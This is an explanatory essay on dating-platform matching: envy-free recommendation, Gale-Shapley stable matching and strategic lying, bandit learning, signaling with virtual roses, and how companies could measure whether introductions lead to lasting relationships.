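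An experiment in South Korea suggests that the effect of limiting users' options depends on whether the limit applies to men or women. In *User Behaviors, User Engagement, and Consequences*, Jung, Lim and colleagues divided 6,327 users of a large dating platform into four groups and varied how many potential partners men and women could view and choose, according to a summary by HKUST (2022), the Hong Kong university where some of them worked. Raising the limit for men produced the most choices, but raising it for women produced the most matches. The summary's explanation is that women became less selective with a higher limit, while men became more selective.

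A company that judged the experiment by activity would therefore raise the men's limit, and one that judged it by matches would raise the women's. Neither measure shows which limit was better for users. If women matched with men they liked less, the extra matches may have been less likely to lead to relationships.

None of these field experiments recorded whether users met. The US experiment counted likes and matches, the Korean one counted choices and matches, and only CoupLink's also counted messages. This gap is especially serious for exposure caps, which deliberately give up matches. In the CoupLink simulation, the remaining matches would have to lead to dates 27% more often to keep the total number of dates the same. They might, since very busy women seldom wrote to their matches, but the live experiment found no increase in messaging.

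### When one user envies another

A cap limits how much attention the most popular users get. It doesn't guarantee anything to users who are rarely shown, or ensure that the app treats similar people alike.

Suppose Mateusz and Imran both want to meet Ruth. If she looks at their profiles, she has a 50% chance of liking Mateusz and a 45% chance of liking Imran. She always looks at the first profile on her list, but gets to the second only half the time. An app that maximizes matches will always put Mateusz first. His chance of a match is then 50% and Imran's is 22.5%, so Mateusz is more than twice as likely to match with Ruth, even though she is only slightly more likely to like him.

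Tomita and Yokoyama describe this using envy, a concept from economics. One user envies another of the same sex if taking the other's places in people's lists would raise their own expected number of matches. Imran envies Mateusz because Imran's chance of a match would be 45% in first place. If the app alternates the order, neither man envies the other. Mateusz's chance becomes 37.5% and Imran's about 33.8%, and the expected total falls only from 0.725 matches to about 0.713.

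An app could always avoid envy by showing everyone in random order, but it would lose many good matches. Tomita and Yokoyama maximise Nash social welfare, which is the product of users' expected numbers of matches, while an ordinary recommender would maximise the sum. Suppose one set of lists gives two users 3 matches and 1 match, and another gives them 1.9 each. The first has the larger sum (4 against 3.8), but the second has the larger product (3.61 against 3). An extra match raises the product most when it goes to the user with the fewest, because going from one match to two doubles the product, while going from three to four raises it by only a third. For Mateusz and Imran, the product is highest when each comes first half the time.

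Their method calculates one product for men and another for women. It adjusts the lists shown to women to raise the men's product, then adjusts the lists shown to men to raise the women's, and repeats. They prove that lists that are best for both sides in this sense are nearly free of envy if each user is similar enough to some others.

In the simulation of 200 men and 200 women, they counted every case in which one user envied another:

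| How the system chose profiles | Expected matches | Cases of envy |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer's interest only | 60 | 4,511 |
| Product of the two predictions | 106 | 1,373 |
| Most matches in total | 111 | 765 |
| Nash social welfare | 90 | 45 |

Maximising Nash social welfare produced 94% less envy than maximising total matches, but also 19% fewer matches. Tomita and Yokoyama somewhat overstate the result when they describe its match rate as competitive.

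Fairness reduces the number of matches only slightly when users want different people, but more when they want the same ones. In simulations with artificial users whose tastes were entirely individual, Nash social welfare produced almost as many matches as the method that maximised them, 136.0 against 136.4. When general popularity made up 80% of each user's taste, it produced 12% fewer.

An app can also compromise between maximising total matches and maximising Nash social welfare. Tomita and Yokoyama tested a setting that moves gradually from the first goal to the second, and applied a faster, approximate version to data from 551 speed daters. Maximising total matches gave 160 matches and 8,460 cases of envy, while maximising Nash social welfare gave 132 matches and 35 cases. A setting close to the Nash end gave 149 matches and 376 cases, which is 7% fewer matches and 96% fewer cases of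 envy than maximising total matches.

These results all come from simulations in which the probability of one user liking another stayed fixed. On a live app, users who got more attention might log in more often or become choosier, which would change the predictions.

A system without envy can also leave users with very unequal results, because the definition treats each user's chance of receiving a like as fixed. If people like a man less often because of his skin colour, he may get few matches even at the top of their lists. Having another man's positions on those lists would not get him more matches, so by this definition he envies nobody.

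## Stable matching theory and its assumptions

The methods described so far decide which profiles users see, and users then find their own partners. A matchmaker could instead assign everyone a partner at once. Economists usually judge such an assignment by whether it is stable, meaning that no two people prefer each other to their assigned partners. Two people who do are called a blocking pair, because they have a reason to ignore the matchmaker and pair off.

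The idea of stable matching comes from David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted in 2013). The two mathematicians imagined a community with equal numbers of men and women, in which each person ranks everyone of the opposite sex without ties. They proved that a stable set of marriages exists for any set of rankings, and gave a procedure, called deferred acceptance, for finding one.

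### Running deferred acceptance by hand

In deferred acceptance, one side proposes and the other provisionally holds its best offer. Suppose the men propose, and everyone has these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mateusz | Ruth | Aisha | Jo |
| Imran | Aisha | Ruth | Jo |
| Callum | Ruth | Aisha | Jo |
| Ruth | Imran | Mateusz | Callum |
| Aisha | Mateusz | Callum | Imran |
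| Jo | Mateusz | Callum | Imran |

1. Mateusz and Callum propose to Ruth, and Imran proposes to Aisha. Ruth holds Mateusz and rejects Callum. Aisha holds Imran.
2. Callum proposes to Aisha, who prefers him to Imran and rejects Imran.
3. Imran proposes to Ruth, who prefers him to Mateusz and rejects Mateusz.
4. Mateusz proposes to Aisha, who prefers him to Callum and rejects Callum.
5. Callum proposes to Jo. Every woman now has a proposal, so the procedure ends and the provisional pairs become final.

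Ruth is matched with Imran, Aisha with Mateusz and Jo with Callum. Jo would rather be with Mateusz, but Mateusz prefers Aisha, so Jo and Mateusz are not a blocking pair.

The procedure has to end because no man proposes to the same woman twice. It also leaves nobody single. Once a woman receives a proposal, she always holds someone, so if every woman had rejected the same man, each would be holding one of the other men, and there aren't enough of them.

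The result is stable because men propose in order of preference and women only switch to men they prefer. If a man prefers some woman to his final partner, he must have proposed to her earlier, and she must have rejected him for someone she liked better. She therefore also prefers her final partner to him.

If there are more men than women, the procedure still works, but some men stay single. Economists later proved that the same people stay single in every stable matching, so choosing a different stable matching never helps them.

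The guarantee depends on there being two separate sides. Gale and Shapley give a counterexample with four roommates, which also applies to a dating service for gay men or lesbians. Suppose Ana likes Bea best, Bea likes Cat best, Cat likes Ana best, and all three rank Dee last. Dee's partner will always want to leave, and one of the other two will always prefer Dee's partner to their own, so no pairing is stable.

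### The advantage of proposing

In the example above, the women could have proposed and the result would have been the same. But many markets have more than one stable matching. Suppose A and B are men, X and Y are women, and they have these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | X | Y |
| B | Y | X |
| X | B | A |
| Y | A | B |

If the men propose, A asks X and B asks Y. Each woman has one proposal, so the procedure stops, and both men get their first choice while both women get their second. If the women propose, X gets B and Y gets A, so the women get their first choices and the men their second. Both matchings are stable because in each, one side doesn't want to change.

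Gale and Shapley proved that proposers always do at least as well under deferred acceptance as in any other stable matching. Suppose men propose, and call a woman possible for a man if some stable matching pairs them. Consider the first time a man is rejected by a woman who is possible for him. She rejects him for a rival, who prefers her to every woman who has not yet rejected him. No woman possible for the rival has rejected him so far, so he cannot do better than her in any stable matching. If a stable matching paired her with the first man, she and the rival would leave their partners for each other, so the matching would not be stable. She therefore cannot be possible for the first man, which means that no woman ever rejects a man for whom she is possible.

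The receivers, by contrast, get the worst partners they could have in any stable matching. Other stable matchings can be a compromise between the two sides. In another of Gale and Shapley's examples, with three men and three women, one stable matching gives the men their first choices and the women their last, another does the reverse, and a third gives all six people their second choice. Deferred acceptance never produces the third, whichever side proposes.

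### Who can gain by lying

When the men propose in the market of A, B, X and Y, X ends up with A, her second choice. Suppose she pretends that A is unacceptable and turns him down. A then proposes to Y, who prefers him to B and drops B. B proposes to X, so her pretense gets her B, her first choice.

If the women propose, A can do the same by pretending that Y is unacceptable. Each of these lies leaves only one stable matching, the one the liar prefers. So whichever matching a procedure picks when everyone is honest, someone can gain by lying.

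Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that no procedure that always produces a stable matching can make honesty the best strategy for everyone. His proof uses three men and three women, and the liar only has to reorder a preference list, without calling anyone unacceptable.

But Roth also showed that deferred acceptance limits who can benefit from lying. A proposer can never gain by misreporting, and no group of proposers can lie together in a way that makes all of them better off. A receiver can gain, but never by lying about her first choice. A designer who gives up stability can remove everyone's reason to lie, for example by letting the men choose partners one at a time, like teams in a sports draft, but then the women have no say in whom they are matched with.

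Roth suggested that colleges could be the receivers when students apply to them, because outsiders can check a college's preferences against grades and exam scores. This solution isn't available in dating, because both sides are individuals and nobody can check whether one person really finds another unacceptable.

Lying successfully also requires knowledge that daters rarely have. If Y had preferred B to A, X's lie would have left X and A single. On a large app, X would know little about what either man or the other women wanted.

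Laboratory evidence suggests that people don't follow the theory closely. In *Clearinghouses for two-sided matching*, Echenique, Wilson and Yariv (2016) found that only 48% of outcomes in their experiment with deferred acceptance were stable. Most of these were the best stable outcome for receivers, although receivers rarely cut acceptable partners from their lists. This implies that proposers often didn't submit their true rankings, even though doing so was their best strategy.

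Bailey and Tovey reach the same outcome in theory. They assume that people lie only as much as they need to, and show that when men propose, every equilibrium produces the women's best stable matching. In an equilibrium, no one can get a better match by changing only their own reported preferences. A service where men propose therefore does not necessarily favour men, though it does if users report their preferences honestly.

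### Stability against total welfare

A stable matching can be a poor one overall. Suppose A and B both prefer X, and X and Y both prefer A. The numbers show how satisfied each person would be, out of 10:

| Pair | His satisfaction | Her satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| A and X | 6 | 6 |
| A and Y | 5 | 5 |
| B and X | 5 | 5 |
| B and Y | 1 | 1 |

The only stable matching is A–X and B–Y, which gives A and X a satisfaction of 6 each and B and Y only 1 each, for a total of 14. The other matching, A–Y and B–X, gives everyone 5, for a total of 20, but it is unstable because A and X would each gain a point by leaving their partners for each other.

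Deferred acceptance can't take this into account because it uses only rankings, which don't show whether a second choice is nearly as good as the first or far worse. A designer who knew how strong each preference was could maximise total satisfaction or the satisfaction of the worst-off person. *Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* (2024) considers both goals, which it calls utilitarian and Rawlsian. In this example, both goals are met by matching A with Y and B with X.

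Roth argues for stability because people will abandon an unstable matching unless someone compels them to accept it. A dating service can't compel anyone, but two people who prefer each other to their assigned partners can leave for each other only if they meet. A service that introduces each person to one partner and doesn't allow browsing could therefore often maintain an unstable matching. It would then be keeping those two people apart for others' benefit, and I doubt either would have agreed to that.

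### When the rankings are wrong

Gale and Shapley assume that everyone knows their preferences and that these don't change. The 13-year study of Berlin speed daters found that people's ideals do change. But the more immediate problem for a dating service is that users rank people they have not met.

Suppose the rankings from the last example came from swipes. Deferred acceptance pairs A with X and B with Y. Now suppose that experience would show each person's real preferences to be these:

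| | First choice on swipes | First choice after experience | Assigned partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | Y | X |
| B | X | X | Y |
| X | A | B | A |
| Y | A | A | B |

All four people ended up with their second choice, when A–Y and B–X would have given all four their first. Only A and X misjudged anyone, each by overrating the other, but B and Y are also worse off as a result. The algorithm worked correctly, since its result is stable according to the rankings it received, but a matching that is stable under mistaken rankings may not be stable under accurate ones.

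The mistake may also be hard to correct. A might discover that he doesn't much like X, but he has never met Y and has no reason to think she would suit him better.

*Stable Matching with Incomplete Information* (2014), by Qingmin Liu, George Mailath and colleagues, extends the definition of stability to markets where firms can't see the quality of workers they have not hired. A firm and a worker break a matching only if the firm can be confident of gaining, given everything it can infer. All the ordinary stable matchings remain stable under this definition, and others can become stable too, because people have less reason to leave when they don't know they would be better off with someone else.

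A service that ranks people by questionnaire will probably get much of each person's ranking wrong, because questionnaires could not predict which speed daters would especially like each other. Running deferred acceptance on those rankings can reduce crowding, since each person gets only one partner, but it can't add information that the questionnaire did not collect.

### Learning preferences while matching

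An algorithm can use the results of earlier pairings to correct the rankings. Computer scientists model this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and must divide the available plays between trying new machines and returning to the best one so far.

*Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (Liu, Mania and Jordan, 2019) extends the multi-armed bandit problem to a two-sided market in which many people learn at once. People on one side start out not knowing whom they prefer and learn from noisy rewards. Those on the other side already know their preferences, so if two people approach the same partner, the partner chooses between them.

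A common solution to the ordinary bandit problem is to rank options by an optimistic estimate:

optimistic estimate = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the person has tried that option. Suppose that in 20 rounds, A has met X 16 times with an average reward of 0.6, and Y four times with an average of 0.5. His estimates are 1.21 for X and 1.72 for Y, so he should try Y next. Y's estimate is higher despite her lower average because he knows less about her. A platform can calculate these estimates for everyone and run deferred acceptance on them in each round.

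With several people, however, optimism can fail in a way that it can't for a single gambler. Take three men and three women whose true rankings are:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | Y | Z |
| B | Y | X | Z |
| C | Z | X | Y |
| X | B | C | A |
| Y | A | B | C |
| Z | C | A | B |

If the men propose and know their own preferences, A, B and C immediately get their first choices, X, Y and Z respectively. But suppose C has never met X and optimistically ranks her above Z. He proposes to X, who drops A for him. A proposes to Y, who drops B for A. B proposes to X, who drops C for B, and C proposes to Z. C ends up with Z, as he would have anyway, but A and B end up with their second choices.

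C never meets X, so he never learns that his estimate of her is wrong, and his mistake leaves A and B worse off in every round. The resulting matching is also stable, because X and Y now have their first choices.

Researchers usually score these algorithms by regret, the total reward a person would have received with a stable partner minus the total they did receive. Here, A's regret grows every round if it is measured against X, his best stable partner, but not if it is measured against Y, his worst. An algorithm can therefore appear to have finished learning when half the users could be doing better.

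The platform could instead have everyone date every possible partner before it settles on a matching. That would fix C's mistake, but with 50 men and 50 women it would take 2,500 first dates, and one date gives only a rough idea of how much one person likes another.

Jagadeesan, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback*, study platforms that can also move money between users. They measure how far a matching is from stability by the smallest subsidy that would stop anyone from wanting to leave. In the welfare example, giving A and X the equivalent of one point each would be enough to keep A–Y and B–X together. If B and Y paid those subsidies, they would still have 4 points each instead of 1, and the matching with the highest total would be stable. This approach suits markets with prices, such as ride-hailing, much better than dating.

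In *Putting Gale & Shapley to Work* (2024), Hosseini, Roy and Zhang aim to guarantee a stable matching when preferences have to be learned. *Learn to Match* (2026) deals with feedback that extends over time, which is closer to how people learn about a partner. But most bandit models assume many short rounds, with everyone returning to the pool after each one. In dating, the most successful pairs leave the pool, the most important feedback takes years, and each exploratory pairing takes an evening of two people's time.

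### Simulated stable matchings and real couples

Users of a dating site might reach something close to a stable matching without any central algorithm. Hitsch and colleagues tested this with deferred acceptance, which is how they predicted couples from first e-mails. They repeated the simulation 100 times, because part of each person's taste was unknown and they had to draw it at random. On average, the simulated couples compare with the site's actual pairs as follows:

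| Correlation between partners | Actual pairs | Simulated stable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Age | .70 | .70 |
| Looks | .31 | .16 |
| Height | .15 | .25 |
| Income | .15 | .10 |
| Education | .12 | .15 |

The fit is good for age, education and income, and worse for looks and height. These correlations were almost the same whether the men or the women proposed. That suggests proposing may give little advantage in a large market, though it doesn't show that the same people paired up each time.

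The researchers also asked whether a central matchmaker could have done better. Men's simulated partners ranked 64 places higher on their lists than their actual partners, and women's ranked 57 places higher, on lists of roughly 1,500 people. But this comparison is biased, because people choose partners partly for qualities missing from the data. To measure the bias, the researchers treated one set of simulated stable couples as if they were the real ones and repeated the test. The apparent gain was even larger, at about 115 places, although no real gain was possible. They concluded that the site was already about as efficient as deferred acceptance.

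Varied tastes seem to have helped people get partners they ranked highly. In the simulation, men's partners were on average 36 places below their first choice, and women's were 28 places below. If everyone had agreed on who was most desirable, the average would have been about 750 places below.

The same method predicted marriages less accurately. After the researchers adjusted the sample to resemble the population of Boston and San Diego, the correlation between partners' education was .19 in the simulated matches, compared with .60 among married couples. One explanation is that many people meet their partners at college or work, which makes couples more alike than their preferences alone would.

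A later experiment suggests that search difficulties also matter on dating platforms. Yoo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets*, studied a platform where users normally face a cost to find out whether someone is interested in them. Users who got this information for free matched with people less like themselves. An earlier version of the paper, *Search Frictions, Sorting, and Matching in Two-Sided Markets*, found that such obstacles made the platform significantly less efficient. The conclusion that users do about as well on their own may therefore hold only for sites where users can easily find out who is interested.

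### Most Compatible, Marriage Pact and Date Drop

The dating app Hinge launched a daily recommendation called Most Compatible in 2018 and said it was based on the Gale–Shapley algorithm. According to the company, users were eight times as likely to go on a date with the recommended person as with others on the app. But the feature pairs people who seem likely to be interested in each other, so it should lead to more dates than an ordinary recommendation whether or not the matching is stable. The figure also doesn't measure how the dates went.

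Two services at Stanford University come closer to Gale and Shapley's model because they give each student one partner at a time. Two students, Sophia Sterling-Angus and Liam McGregor, started Marriage Pact as a project in 2017. It compares answers to a questionnaire and, according to Founded's *How this Stanford student built a no swipe dating app*, draws on the stable marriage problem. The Stanford Daily reported that more than 4,000 students, over half of Stanford's undergraduates, answered within five days. The service had reached more than 60 campuses when the newspaper published *How the Stanford Marriage Pact spread to more than 60 campuses in a year*.

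Feedback from the first year included reports of hundreds of dates and a handful of lasting relationships. Those relationships amount to well under 1% of the roughly 2,000 pairs, although some couples may not have replied. Nobody knows how many relationships would have formed if the service had paired the same students at random.

Stanford Magazine reported that the algorithm had paired at least two longtime couples, numerous exes and six pairs of siblings. "Our algorithm must kind of work," Sterling-Angus said. The couples and exes are mildly encouraging, but we can't judge the algorithm by them without knowing how many other couples took part and weren't paired together. The sibling matches suggest that the algorithm rewarded similar answers, which siblings often give. They also show that a stable matching can include useless pairs if the system lacks an obvious fact about two people, such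 as that they are related.

Date Drop, which students founded in 2025, gives each participant a new partner every week. Nearly 2,500 undergraduates took part in its first round that October, according to The Stanford Daily's *Matchmaking platform 'Date Drop' delivers weekly love to undergrads* (2025). Its co-founder Henry Weng specialises in matching theory, as The Asia Business Daily's *Date Drop fever at Stanford University* notes. By January 2026 the service had more than 3,400 users, and Weng said that 58% of users came back four weeks later, in The Stanford Daily's *Date Drop returns following cease and desist* (2026). (The legal letter came from Marriage Pact, which accused Date Drop of copying parts of its questionnaire and branding.)

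The 58% is hard to interpret, since users who find a partner also leave. Weng has also claimed that Date Drop's pairings lead to dates at about ten times the rate of matches on apps like Tinder. But Tinder users can collect dozens of matches, while a Date Drop user gets one a week with someone on the same campus. Even if the claim is right, the difference could come from scarcity and convenience as easily as from a better algorithm.

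Date Drop collects data on which pairs went on dates and uses them to refine its predictions, according to Trend Hunter's *Date Drop By The Relationship Company Sends One Match Weekly* (2026). Going on a date is much closer to the outcome users want than a swipe is, and the weekly rounds resemble a bandit model's. But like a swiping app, Date Drop has no outcome data for pairs it never introduces.

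None of these services has published evidence that stable matching itself improves relationships. A service could test this by randomly assigning campuses to either deferred acceptance or a simpler way of pairing students, using the same compatibility scores for both, and asking a year later which pairs were still together.

### A rose for the people you mean it for

Most dating apps don't collect full rankings from users, and when likes are unlimited, a receiver can't tell whether the sender likes them best or has liked a hundred others. One remedy is to give each user a few special signals to send. *Propose with a rose* (Lee and Niederle, 2014) tested this with a South Korean dating company in 2008.

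The company ran two online events with 613 participants in total, counting twice anyone who attended both. Each participant could propose to up to ten people over five days and attach a virtual rose to a proposal to show special interest. A randomly chosen 20% had eight roses, and everyone else had two. Receivers then had four days to answer, and if they accepted a proposal, the company sent both people each other's phone numbers.

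Receivers accepted 295 of the 1,921 proposals. After adjusting for differences between senders and comparing proposals to the same receiver, Lee and Niederle estimated that a rose raised the chance of acceptance by 3.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. This was about three-quarters of the benefit of being a sender whom the company scored as moderately desirable rather than among the least desirable.

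People might have saved their roses for proposals that were likely to succeed anyway, which would make roses look more effective than they were. The random allocation helps rule this out. Among women with two roses, 22% had at least one proposal accepted, compared with 33% of women with eight. Among men who lived in or around Seoul and had fully verified profiles, the figures were 31% and 45%.

The effect depended on who received the rose. Moderately desirable people were 7.8 percentage points more likely to accept a proposal that came with a rose. Roses had no effect on the most desirable people, presumably because they already expected others to be keen on them. Roses mostly worked best when the sender was more desirable than the receiver, who might otherwise have doubted that the interest was serious.

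Whether roses help everyone is less clear, because the people with eight roses may have won acceptances that would otherwise have gone to someone else. Lee and Niederle argue against this, citing their finding that receivers who got at least one rose accepted about 0.26 more proposals than similar receivers who got none. But that comparison covers only 97 people, the evidence for a difference is weak, and the company did not choose at random who would receive a rose. The experiment also ended with the exchange of phone numbers, so it can't show whether roses led to more dates or better relationships.

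Many participants used their roses badly. About 32% of men and 69% of women sent proposals without a rose while they still had some, and roughly 30% of roses went to the most desirable people, on whom they had no effect.

When daters use roses strategically, however, a rose becomes a less reliable sign of whom the sender likes best. The American Economic Association lets job candidates send signals to two employers, and advises that these "should not be thought of as indicating your top two choices." It suggests signaling to employers who would interview a candidate only if they knew the candidate was interested. A dater who follows the same advice may skip the person they like best and send the rose to someone who might otherwise doubt their interest. A recommender that treats every rose as a first choice will then learn the wrong ranking from its most skilful users.

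## Measuring relationships after the match

The South Korean experiment with roses ended when the company sent out phone numbers, and most of the other field experiments described so far stopped earlier. To learn which introductions lead to good relationships, a platform has to find out what happened to people who may no longer use it.

### Ways of finding out

In October 2018 Hinge launched a feature called "We Met". A few days after two matched users exchange phone numbers in the app, Hinge asks both whether they went on a date and how it went (Engadget, 2018). Hinge promises in *What is We Met* that matches will never see each other's answers. The company uses the answers to improve recommendations and to identify people who behave badly, for example by standing someone up or getting too drunk, according to CNN (2018).

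Hinge asked for more detail while testing the feature. Its chief executive, Justin McLeod, told VentureBeat that the results were "pretty consistent" and came down to chemistry and conversation, so the company kept the questions short. Hinge can therefore learn from the answers that a date went badly, but little about what it should do differently.

An app can also ask users why they are deleting their accounts. This exit survey can identify couples who have just decided they no longer need the app, perhaps after a few weeks together, but it misses anyone who stops using the app without deleting their account. If someone reports a new relationship and later rejoins, the company can guess that the relationship ended.

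Paid matchmakers often keep better records. IBJ records engagements, and one of South Korea's largest matchmaking companies recorded marriages. *Preferences and Choice Constraints in Marital Sorting* (Lee, 2008) uses that company's data on 20,689 people, 13.4% of whom married through the service. The data include whether each person in a proposed pair wanted a first date and then a second, and whether the pair married. Korea's individual matchmakers also had a reason to track marriages, because they charged a bonus of about 2 million won (roughly $2,000) when a client married.

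### What the records miss

By the end of December, a pair introduced in January has had eleven months to become a couple, while a pair introduced in November has had one. If a company changes its algorithm in the summer and counts couples at the end of the year, the new algorithm will look worse even if it is just as good. The company has to compare pairs at the same point after they matched, such as six months, and wait until the newer pairs reach it.

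Many users also never answer. In Hinge's early tests, 90% of members said their first dates were great and 72% wanted a second, but these figures describe only the people who replied. Suppose 1,000 people go on dates and half want a second date. If 36% of the pleased half reply and 14% of the disappointed half do, the company gets 180 positive answers and 70 negative ones, which is also 72% positive.

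The company could still tell which of two algorithms arranged better dates if people replied in the same pattern under both. But an algorithm that arranges more bad dates may get fewer replies about them. Asking both people helps distinguish mutual from one-sided interest, but only when both answer. If each person replies 30% of the time, independently of the other, the company hears from both people about only 9% of dates.

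Even complete answers would cover only the pairs that the app introduced. But a company can randomly assign users to one of two algorithms and compare the results without knowing how the other pairs would have fared. Each group's average result shows roughly how the other group would have done with that algorithm, as long as the two groups don't affect each other.

### How many matches a test needs

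Suppose 1.0% of matches become relationships and a new algorithm would raise that to 1.1%. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference (5% significance). A common rule of thumb gives the number of matches it needs in each group:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two rates, 0.0105, and d is the difference between them, 0.001. The answer is about 166,000 matches per group. (The 16 is rounded up from 15.7, which would give 163,000.)

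The comparison needs this many matches because relationships are rare and the improvement is small. With 166,000 matches in each group, the old algorithm would produce about 1,660 relationships and the new one about 1,826. The difference between two such groups varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 59, so the company would probably detect a gain of 166. With a tenth as many matches, the expected gain would be 17 relationships and the standard deviation 19, so the company could easily miss it.

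Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.05% would take about 650,000 matches per group. If only 20% of users answered the follow-up question, the original test would need 830,000 matches per group, and the answers could still be biased. The formula also assumes that matches are independent, but one user may have dozens, so a real test would need more matches.

The CoupLink simulation implied about 950 matches a day in the Tokyo region. At that rate, collecting 332,000 matches across both groups would take nearly a year, and the company would then have to wait for the relationships to develop.

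Earlier events are more common, so tests of them can be much smaller. The next table uses invented rates and assumes that the new algorithm raises each of them by a tenth:

| Outcome per match | Old rate | New rate | Matches needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged phone numbers | 20% | 22% | 6,600 |
| First date | 10% | 11% | 15,000 |
| Second date | 5% | 5.5% | 32,000 |
| Relationship | 1.0% | 1.1% | 166,000 |

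### When a second date can stand in for a relationship

A surrogate is a proxy that a company measures early to estimate a later outcome. Hinge has used exchanged phone numbers as a surrogate, counting each exchange as a date in its figure for dates from Most Compatible, according to a student paper published by the Harvard Digital Data Design Institute. Some people who exchanged numbers presumably never met.

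A surrogate can be strongly correlated with relationships and still be misleading about a new algorithm. Suppose that under the old algorithm 5% of matches lead to a second date and 20% of those second dates lead to a relationship, so 1.0% of matches become relationships. A new algorithm raises the second-date rate to 6%. If 20% of second dates still lead to relationships, the relationship rate per match rises to 1.2%. But if the extra second dates come from pairs with strong physical attraction and incompatible plans, the share of second dates that lead to relationships might fall to 15%. The relationship rate per match would then be 0.9%, a tenth lower than before, even though second dates rose by a fifth.

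A second date is a valid surrogate here only if the algorithm affects relationships solely by changing who has a second date. Among pairs with the same second-date outcome, the chances of a lasting relationship should then not depend on which algorithm introduced them. A company can check this by occasionally following pairs from both algorithms for a year or two. A surrogate that is valid for one change to the algorithm can still fail for the next, especially if the company has started training the algorithm to maximise second dates.

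Lee's data provide some of the best evidence for early signals. Lee fitted a model of people's preferences to all the outcomes, including marriages, then refitted it using only first-date outcomes. The two versions predicted very similar patterns in who would marry whom. But this tests which traits people look for in a spouse. It doesn't show that a good first date predicts whether a particular couple will marry, let alone be happy. The company's clients also paid about 900,000 won for a year's membership, around 3.5% of the average annual income, so they had reason to treat a first date as a step towards marriage.

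Petrova (2026) describes a study of US college students that found the arrival of dating apps substantially increased sexual activity without a corresponding rise in committed relationships. Reports of sexual assault were also higher. A company that used in-person meetings as a proxy for lasting relationships could have counted all of this as progress.

Surrogates can also mislead a company about what to encourage. Hinge (2025) found that likes on written answers were 47% more likely to lead to a date than likes on photos, and launched an AI feature to help users improve their answers. But people who take the time to read a profile may already be keener to meet, in which case getting everyone else to like text instead of photos would change little. Hinge would need a randomised test to find out whether encouraging likes on text leads to more dates.

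### Learning when most outcomes are missing

A company can use both plentiful surrogates and rare outcomes. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (Takehi, Asami and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called HyPeR that combines them. Off-policy learning means training a new recommender on records from an old one.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that 1,000 pairs go on a first date and 300 of them have a second. The company predicts from past data that 20% of pairs with a second date will form a relationship, compared with 2% of the others. It also learns the outcome for 200 pairs chosen at random. Of those 200 pairs, 70 had a second date and 13 formed a relationship.

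1. Using only the surrogate, the company predicts 300 × 0.20 + 700 × 0.02 = 74 relationships. This uses every pair but will be wrong if the past percentages no longer hold.
2. Using only the known outcomes, it multiplies 13 by five and gets 65. This is right on average but depends heavily on which pairs it happened to sample. Here, 35% of the sample had a second date, compared with 30% of all pairs, so 65 is probably too high.
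3. To combine the two, it first works out what the surrogate would have predicted for the sample, which is 70 × 0.20 + 130 × 0.02 = 16.6. The real figure was 3.6 lower. Scaled up to all 1,000 pairs, the shortfall is 18, so the combined estimate is 74 − 18 = 56.

The combined estimate uses the surrogate to correct for an unusual sample and the known outcomes to correct errors in the surrogate. HyPeR applies the same approach to adjusting a recommender. It also gives more weight to records of recommendations that the new recommender would make more often than the old one did.

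Takehi and colleagues prove that the method is right on average under two conditions that dating apps will struggle to meet. First, the old recommender must have had some chance of making every possible recommendation, so the app can't have filtered any out. Second, the chance that the company learns an outcome can depend on what it knew about the user beforehand, but not on the outcome itself.

To see how much the second condition matters, suppose 60 of the 1,000 pairs formed relationships, and 30% of those couples answer the survey but only 15% of the other pairs do. The company would get 159 answers, 18 of them from couples. If it assumed that everyone was equally likely to answer, it would estimate 113 relationships, nearly twice the true number, and the combined method would do barely better. To address this, the company could pick a few hundred users at random and try hard to reach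 all of them, by phoning them or paying them to respond. That small sample could be more useful than thousands of voluntary replies.

The researchers tested HyPeR on artificial data and on records from a short-video platform, where 1,411 users had each watched all 3,317 videos. They aimed to recommend videos that people would watch for longer, and hid 80% of the watching times by default. HyPeR beat methods that relied only on the surrogates or mainly on the known outcomes. When known outcomes were very scarce in the artificial data, giving the surrogates some weight as goals in their own right improved results, because the reduction in random error outweighed the bias.

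The video test was much easier than a test of dating matches would be. Two of the four surrogates were calculated from the watching time itself, and the researchers could check any recommendation because every user had seen all 3,317 videos. A dating service can't check every possible match this way, because no user can date that many people and report on each relationship.

### Couples who met online and offline

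Academic researchers can survey couples directly instead of relying on a company's records. These surveys compare ways of meeting rather than algorithms, and their results conflict on whether couples who met online do better or worse than those who met offline.

The psychologist John Cacioppo and colleagues surveyed 19,131 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012, more than a third of whom had met their spouse online. By the time of the survey, 5.96% of the couples who had met online had broken up, compared with 7.67% of the others, according to *Marital satisfaction and break-ups differ across on-line and off-line meeting venues* from The Journalist's Resource. Average marital satisfaction was 5.64 out of 7 for people who had met their spouse online and 5.48 for those who had not.

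eHarmony later submitted this survey to Britain's advertising regulator. The University of Chicago's *Meeting online leads to happier, more enduring marriages* disclosed that eHarmony had commissioned the survey, that Cacioppo was a paid adviser to the company, and that a co-author had run its research laboratory. An agreement made before the analysis prevented eHarmony from influencing publication, and independent statisticians oversaw the work. The funding is a reason for caution, but a more basic limitation is the small difference in satisfaction, which the statistician Giles Hooker called "pretty small cheese" in a comment quoted by Knight Science Journalism (2013).

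Selection could easily explain differences this small. The survey covered only people who had married, so it left out couples who met online and split up before marrying. Cacioppo also acknowledged that people who met online might differ in personality or in how much they wanted a long-term relationship.

For *Marriage, Choice, and Couplehood in the Age of the Internet*, Rosenfeld (2017) followed 3,009 US adults who had partners in 2009, contacting them again up to 2015. After adjusting for how long couples had been together and other differences, he found that the odds of breaking up were 1.10 times as high for couples who had met online as for those who had met offline. The unadjusted odds were 2.46 times as high, but the couples who had met online had been together for an average of 4.4 years when the study began, compared with 19.1 years for the others, and newer relationships end more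 often.

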